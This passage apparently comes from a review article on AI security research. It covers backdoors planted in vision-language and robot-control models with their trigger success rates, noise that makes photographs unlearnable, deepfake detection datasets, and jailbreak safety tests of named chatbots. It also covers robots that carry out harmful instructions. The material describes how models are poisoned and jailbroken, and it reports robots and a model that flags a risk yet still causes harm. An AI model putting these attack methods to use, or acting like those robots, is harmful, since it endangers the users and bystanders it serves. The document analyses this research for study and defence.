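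With about 1 percent of the fine-tuning data poisoned, text triggers worked nearly every time, and the models answered ordinary questions about as well as before. Image triggers were much less reliable. A small patch succeeded at most 37 percent of the time, while patterns spread over the whole image sometimes reached 100 percent. The patch mostly needed more poisoned data. At 5 percent, with the language part of the model retrained, it succeeded 60 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the attack's aim.

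When an attack combined text and image triggers, the backdoor depended mostly on the text. In one test of the harmful-request backdoor on Qwen, the text trigger alone worked 99.2 percent of the time, the image trigger alone 3.6 percent, and the two together 99.6 percent. An attacker would have to overcome this reliance on text to build a backdoor that only a certain object in view can set off, for instance in a robot.

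*BackdoorVLM* compares no defenses, and lists this among its limitations. For text-only models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorLLM*, with Ma as a co-author, cover both attacks and defenses. Other groups have since proposed defenses for vision-language models:

- CleanSight, from *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), works while the model is in use. It looks for parts of the image that draw the model's attention away from the text, and removes them.
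- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, repair the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model. They find the channels that react most strongly to small disturbances and reset them to their values before fine-tuning. Attack success fell to near zero.

CleanSight removes pieces of an image, so it has no obvious way to handle text triggers, which worked best in *BackdoorVLM*. The repair by Liu and colleagues requires the original values, which developers can download if they started from an open model.

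### Unlearnable photographs

The owner of the data can use poisoning too. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, from the University of Melbourne, Deakin and Peking University, make unlearnable examples by adding faint noise to photographs. They choose the noise δ by solving

min over θ of E [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

This is the adversarial training objective with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The search also uses PGD, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, but moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss.

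The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows why this stops learning. Its cat image gave a sum of 2 and a loss of 0.13. Changing each pixel by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss gives pixel values of 121, 109, 101 and 107, a sum of 6 and a loss of 0.002. Training corrects a model in proportion to the slope of the loss, which has fallen from 0.12 to 0.0025, so the image now changes the model nearly fifty times less. The noise has in effect already made the model's answer right, so the model learns very little about cats from the image.

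The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on clean test images after training on either clean data or protected data in which each image has its own noise.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean training data | Protected training data |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.0 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 14.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.4 | 12.2 |

Using one noise pattern for a whole class worked even better on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 16.4 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

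These figures apply only when every training image carries the noise. When 80 percent of CIFAR-10 was protected, the model still reached 86.9 percent accuracy because it could learn from the remaining clean images. Training on those clean images alone gave 84.3 percent, so the protected images added little.

The noise also depends on the labels. Noise that makes a picture easy to classify as "cat" may do nothing if the collector labels it "animal". *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023), by Jiaming Zhang, Ma, Jiang and four others at Beijing Jiaotong University, Fudan and two other institutions, addresses this by ignoring labels. The method sorts the images into clusters by their CLIP embeddings, then creates one noise pattern per cluster that pushes its images toward the center of a wrong cluster. It also worked against training services from Microsoft Azure and Baidu. But it still assumes that all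 the images are protected, which might be realistic for a social network that adds noise to every upload but isn't for a single user.

Removing the protection is fairly easy. In the original tests by Huang and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 to 79 percent, and changes to the training images, such as blanking out a patch or blending two images, raised it to at most 58.5 percent. A later method made the noise more resistant to adversarial training. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studied a related kind of noise, meant to stop image generators from imitating a person or object, and found that many of the pixel changes were close to the maximum allowed size before JPEG compression and clustered around zero afterward.

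Someone who posts photographs today can expect little from this protection. The noise may spoil the pictures for a collector who trains a simple classifier on them without precautions. But the owner cannot update the noise after posting, and the collector can wait for a better way to remove it. The noise is also not designed to stop an already trained model from recognizing what is in a picture. In a face recognition test, Huang and colleagues protected 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000. The trained model recognized only 16 percent of those people's clean photographs, compared with 86 percent for everyone else. But it could still tell fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, which is all a company needs to search for matching faces. It had learned to compare faces from the other people's photographs.

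### Deepfakes from the internet

Photos and videos that people post can also be used to make deepfakes. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (2022) explains that early detectors were trained on fakes that researchers had made with few actors, scenes and programs. The videos in the WildDeepfake dataset (2020) instead come entirely from the internet, where the makers, tools and subjects vary.

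The dataset contains 1,180,099 face images from 707 videos, according to *Leveraging Deep Learning Approaches for Deepfake Detection* (2023). The images form 7,314 sequences, which each follow one face and average about 160 frames. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2024), which adapts a vision-language model to detect deepfakes, reports 3,805 real and 3,509 fake sequences and uses the 806 sequences set aside for testing.

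A separate team found the same weakness in detectors a year later. For *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) collected 1,869 deepfake videos from YouTube and Bilibili and concluded that existing detectors were not ready for real use.

*Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents RedFace, a set of more than 60,000 forged images and 1,000 videos made with nine commercial online services. Detectors were still of limited practical use on this dataset, in tests that included simulated sharing on social networks. RedFace represents current fakes better than WildDeepfake, whose videos predate today's generators, but both are collections of manipulated faces. A video generated entirely from a text prompt may contain no face, and it has no original footage that a swapped face could fail to match. Good scores on either dataset would therefore be weak evidence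 that a detector can recognize such a video.

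## Safety tests of large models and robots

Safety tests of large models check whether a model will produce harmful material when a user asks for it. The group's main test of this kind dates from January 2026. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models that write text: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8. They also tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5.

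### What the safety report measured

The text models went through four kinds of test:

- Fixed benchmarks: five published sets of prompts. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 requests that a model ought to refuse, and BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias.
- Jailbreaks: 30 attack methods, each tried on the same 100 harmful requests.
- Languages: the model reads prompts and responses in 18 languages and decides whether they are safe. This measures its skill as a moderator. A model can be good at spotting harmful text and still write it.
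- Regulations: questions based on the EU's AI Act, a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the Singapore financial regulator's principles for AI.

Ma and colleagues also gave these models prompts that combine images and text, using both ordinary benchmark items and ready-made attacks. They gave the image generators harmful prompts, jailbreaks and a test based on Chinese regulations.

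Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged most of the responses. Its standard was strict enough to penalize answers that many people would not mind a chatbot giving. Gemini 3 Pro lost a point for explaining that DNA, fingerprints and phone records help to catch murderers, and GPT-5.2 lost one for suggesting polite excuses to a user who did not want to have lunch with an overweight colleague.

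In the regulation tests, GPT-5.2 complied with 90.22 percent of the rules on average and Grok 4.1 Fast with 45.97 percent. Qwen3-VL failed one item because it wrote a memo in favor of live face recognition by the police at public gatherings. The AI Act restricts the use of such systems, and arguing for them in a memo does not count as use. The compliance rate is therefore a better measure of a model's caution on regulated subjects than of whether its maker obeys the law.

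### Why the scores for one model differ so much

| Model | Safe rate, text benchmarks (%) | Safe rate, 30 text attacks (%) | Worst-case safety, 30 text attacks (%) | Safe rate, image-and-text attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 54.26 | 6 | 97.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 41.17 | 2 | 75.44 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09 | 31.43 | 0 | 58.68 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 33.42 | 0 | 78.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 46.39 | 4 | 68.34 |

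GPT-5.2 ranked first in every column, but its safe rate fell from 91.59 percent on the benchmarks to 54.26 percent under attack, and it withstood all 30 attacks on only 6 of the 100 requests. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked last on the benchmarks but second under attack, so a benchmark score is a poor predictor of how safe a model is under attack.

The gap between 54.26 and 6 percent is largely arithmetic, because a single success out of 30 is enough to lose a request. If the attacks had succeeded or failed independently of one another, the chance of a request surviving all of them would have been

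0.5426³⁰ ≈ 0.00000001,

or about one in a hundred million. Almost certainly none of the 100 requests would have survived. Six did, so GPT-5.2 seems to resist certain requests however the attacker disguises them. Under the same assumption, a model that withstood 91 percent of single attempts would also end up with worst-case safety of 6 percent. The figure can only fall as testers add attacks, so it makes little sense to compare a result from 30 attacks with one from ten.

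The two figures also come from different judges. Qwen3Guard produced the safe rate, while worst-case safety relies on the judge supplied with each attack, which might be a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Because these judges' errors add up, a perfectly safe model would score only 21 percent on worst-case safety if each judge wrongly reported a successful attack 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

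Qwen3Guard classified 80.76 percent of GPT-5.2's responses as refusals but only 54.26 percent as safe, so it must have labeled more than a quarter of the responses as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues explain that a model sometimes refuses at first and then supplies the harmful content anyway. Qwen3Guard may also label a refusal unsafe when the refusal repeats harmful wording. Having people check a sample of the responses would help distinguish between these explanations.

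Attacks that ran over several turns and adapted to the model's answers worked best, while fixed templates had limited success. Safety could also vary by language. Under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97 percent of the time in English and 3 percent in Chinese.

The 97.24 percent for attacks with images is not comparable with the 54.26 percent for text, because it comes from three ready-made collections of attack prompts, which cannot adapt to the model under test. Ma and colleagues left out attacks that query the model repeatedly, because preparing the images takes too long and gives unstable results. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the attack collections than on the ordinary image-and-text benchmarks, where its safe rate was 92.14 percent, so the ready-made attacks were probably weak. Ma and colleagues still consider it reasonable to expect strong safety against query-based attacks,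 though their own results on text give little support for that.

### Checking the figures

Several numbers in the report conflict. The summary gives Grok 4.1 Fast 45.97 percent for multilingual safety, but its four scores in the detailed results (0.82, 0.70, 0.54 and 0.41 out of 1) average about 62 percent. The 45.97 percent figure is its average in the regulation tests, so somebody probably copied the wrong number. For the image generators, the summary gives safe rates of 60.00 and 47.94 percent on the ordinary benchmark, but the detailed results give 52 and 40 percent.

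The report lists 331 tested prompts for StrongREJECT, which has only 313. The published scores can't come from either number of prompts, because they are all multiples of one sixtieth (96.67 percent is 58 out of 60). The models may have answered only 60 prompts.

The paper and the project's website differ most on worst-case safety. The website lists 82 percent for GPT-5.2, 12 percent for Doubao 1.8 and 4 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, while the paper lists 6, 0 and 4 percent. The website may show results from an earlier run. The paper's figures are safer to use because its table and discussion agree.

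A second version of the paper, posted a day after the first, omits Doubao 1.8. The public version history contains no explanation. Seedream 4.5, also from ByteDance, remains in the paper, and the website still includes both models.

The test covered Alibaba's Qwen3-VL but also relied on Alibaba's models to select prompts and judge results. A Qwen model removed the easy prompts from three of the five text benchmarks, Qwen3Guard judged the responses, and Qwen3-VL judged pictures in the test on Chinese regulations. Removing the easy prompts could lower Qwen3-VL's score, because prompts that are hard for one Qwen model are probably hard for the others, while a judge from the same family could raise it by missing the same problems that Qwen3-VL misses.

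The scores are consistent with both effects. Qwen3-VL tied with GPT-5.2 on the two unfiltered benchmarks and scored lower on the three filtered ones, by 53 points on BBQ. On the four benchmarks that Qwen3Guard judged, Qwen3-VL's average was within one point of GPT-5.2's. This doesn't prove a bias, because BBQ also tests a different skill from the others. Having another company's judge score the same responses would be an inexpensive check.

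Some of the test tools came from the group itself. Ma and Jiang co-wrote the work behind VLJailbreakBench, one of the three image-and-text attack collections. Safe rates on it ranged from 41.72 percent for Doubao 1.8 to 98.54 percent for GPT-5.2, a wider spread than on the other two. Ma also co-wrote SafeEvalAgent, which turns the text of a regulation into test questions and grades the answers. Zilong Wang, a co-author of the safety report, was first author of GenBreak, an attack on image generators. Two further test sets, one multilingual and one on Chinese regulations, were still private when the report came out, so outsiders could not repeat those tests.

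How the image generators compare on GenBreak depends on whether refusals count as safe. Ma and colleagues report a worst-case safe rate of 54.00 percent for Nano Banana Pro and 19.67 percent for Seedream 4.5. They count only harmless pictures as safe in this test, although they also count refusals in the ordinary benchmark. If refusals are included, the rates are 72 and 62 percent, and Seedream 4.5 does better than Nano Banana Pro on nudity and violence. Seedream 4.5 is weakest on hateful imagery, which it produced in response to 84 percent of GenBreak's prompts.

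Ma and colleagues call their findings "indicative rather than exhaustive". They warn that models change after testing, that a uniform protocol can disadvantage models with specialized safeguards, and that nobody should use the results to penalize a developer. These caveats are sensible, but none concerns the choice of judges.

### An outside test of the same models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested three of the models for Cisco, which sells security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 470 attacks within longer conversations.

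| Attack success rate (%) | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |

The prompts and judges differ from those in the safety report, so the percentages do not match, but the pattern is the same. GPT-5.2 was again the most robust of the three models, and conversations were again more dangerous than single prompts. Whether Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Pro ranked second depended on a setting that a user of a finished product may never see.

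Newer models have since replaced these. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of household robots, tested the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and xAI that November, which were then GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. The January figures are now more useful for learning how to read safety scores than for choosing a chatbot.

### Robots that an attacker manipulates

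Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a filter can stop a harmful sentence before anybody reads it but cannot undo a robot's movement, and a robot may have only milliseconds for a safety check. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey led from Fudan, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add that each new ability gives attackers another way to attack. An attacker can fool a robot arm through what it sees, as with a face-recognition camera, but can also make the arm move.

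The group's AttackVLA benchmark covers cases where the user gives a harmless instruction but an attacker has tampered with the robot's model or with what the robot sees or reads. Its HazardArena benchmark covers cases where the robot carries out a harmful instruction without any tampering.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine existing attacks in simulation, each on up to three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast), and then tested three of the attacks on a real Franka robot arm. Most of the attacks only make a robot fail or freeze. One of these, FreezeVLA, which Ma and Jiang co-wrote, kept OpenVLA motionless in 95 percent of trials, SpatialVLA in 73 percent and π0-fast in 60 percent.

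The paper's own, more ambitious attack, BackdoorVLA, plants a backdoor that makes the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker when a certain object is in view and the instruction contains a certain word. In simulation, with 4 percent of the training demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded 75 percent of the time on OpenVLA, 52 percent on SpatialVLA and 48 percent on π0-fast, an average of 58.4 percent. On a real arm running π0-fast, it succeeded 50 percent of the time. That arm completed only 60 percent of its ordinary tasks, so its poor general performance may explain many of the failed attacks.

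In simulation, a trigger word alone worked better than a trigger object alone (67 percent versus 46 percent). The group's backdoor tests on vision-language models had shown the same reliance on text.

The figures for attacks that merely disrupt a robot are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues count every failed task as a success for the attacker, including tasks the robot would have failed anyway. Without the trigger, backdoored copies of SpatialVLA completed only 14 to 23 percent of the tasks in one of the four simulated sets, so an attack that had no effect on them would still score about 80 percent.

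The same problem affects the hardware test. A printed pattern in the camera's view made the real arm fail 42.5 percent of the time, but the backdoored arm failed 40 percent of its ordinary tasks with no attack. If the arm was equally unreliable before the attack, the pattern made almost no difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and call for better measures. BackdoorVLA's results are more convincing, because a robot is unlikely to perform the attacker's exact sequence by accident.

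None of the defenses tested against BackdoorVLA was usable. Adding noise to the camera image left the attack's success rate on OpenVLA unchanged at about 75 percent, and screening the instructions with a language model reduced it to 55 percent. Adding a protective sentence before each instruction reduced it to zero but also stopped the robot from completing ordinary tasks.

### Robots that carry out harmful instructions

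A robot that fails to hand a knife to a baby may be avoiding harm, or it may lack the skill. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing each harmful task with safe ones that need much the same movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the harmful one. A robot that manages the safe version has the skill to carry out the harmful one.

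The benchmark has 51 tasks, and the main experiment used ten pairs of tasks in simulation. Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the harmful ones. By the end of training, π0 completed 36 percent of the safe tasks and 33 percent of the harmful ones.

The 33 percent figure understates the danger because π0 got to the point where harm was imminent in 61 percent of the harmful trials. Many of these trials then failed for reasons such as a poor grip, as when a robot drops the power bank just above the stove, and not because the robot refused the task.

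Chen and colleagues repeated the test with π0 on a real Franka arm, running 100 trials per instruction and using a soft mannequin in place of a child. Refusal training (last column) adds demonstrations in which the robot receives a harmful instruction, approaches the object and then returns to a resting position.

| Tasks completed by the real arm (%) | Safe version | Harmful version | Harmful version after refusal training |
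|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 0 |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 1 |
| Discard a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 0 |
| Mix cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 1 |
| Discard valuables | 42 | 41 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 0.4 |

Chen and colleagues call the rise in harmful actions "hazard amplification". A simple explanation is that training made the robot more skillful without teaching it to refuse, so it completed more tasks, including harmful ones. Refusal training taught it to refuse with little loss of skill, and the average for safe tasks rose slightly, to 47.4 percent.

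It is less clear how well the models would refuse when faced with new dangers, because the refusal demonstrations and the test come from the same set of paired scenarios. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs whose safe and harmful versions look alike, which suggests that the models had learned to recognize particular phrases or scenes. Refusal training also may not help against BackdoorVLA, where the user's request is harmless and the model has no reason to refuse it.

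Chen and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model as a guard that stops the robot before it does harm. The guard caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a ring. It also raised a false alarm on a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

In simulation, Chang and colleagues at the CISPA research center in Germany found the same link between skill and harm. After they trained π0 on hazard-free tasks, the share of dangerous scenes in which it caused harm rose from 2.0 to 13.8 percent. For its successor, π0.5, the share rose from 19.0 to 34.6 percent. They also noted as a limitation that HazardArena names the hazard in the instruction. In many of their own scenes, only the camera image shows the hazard, as when a user says "close the microwave" and a cat is blocking the door.

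When Chang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether such instructions were risky, it classified 89 percent of them as risky. It still caused harm in 39 percent of the trials in which it controlled the robot.
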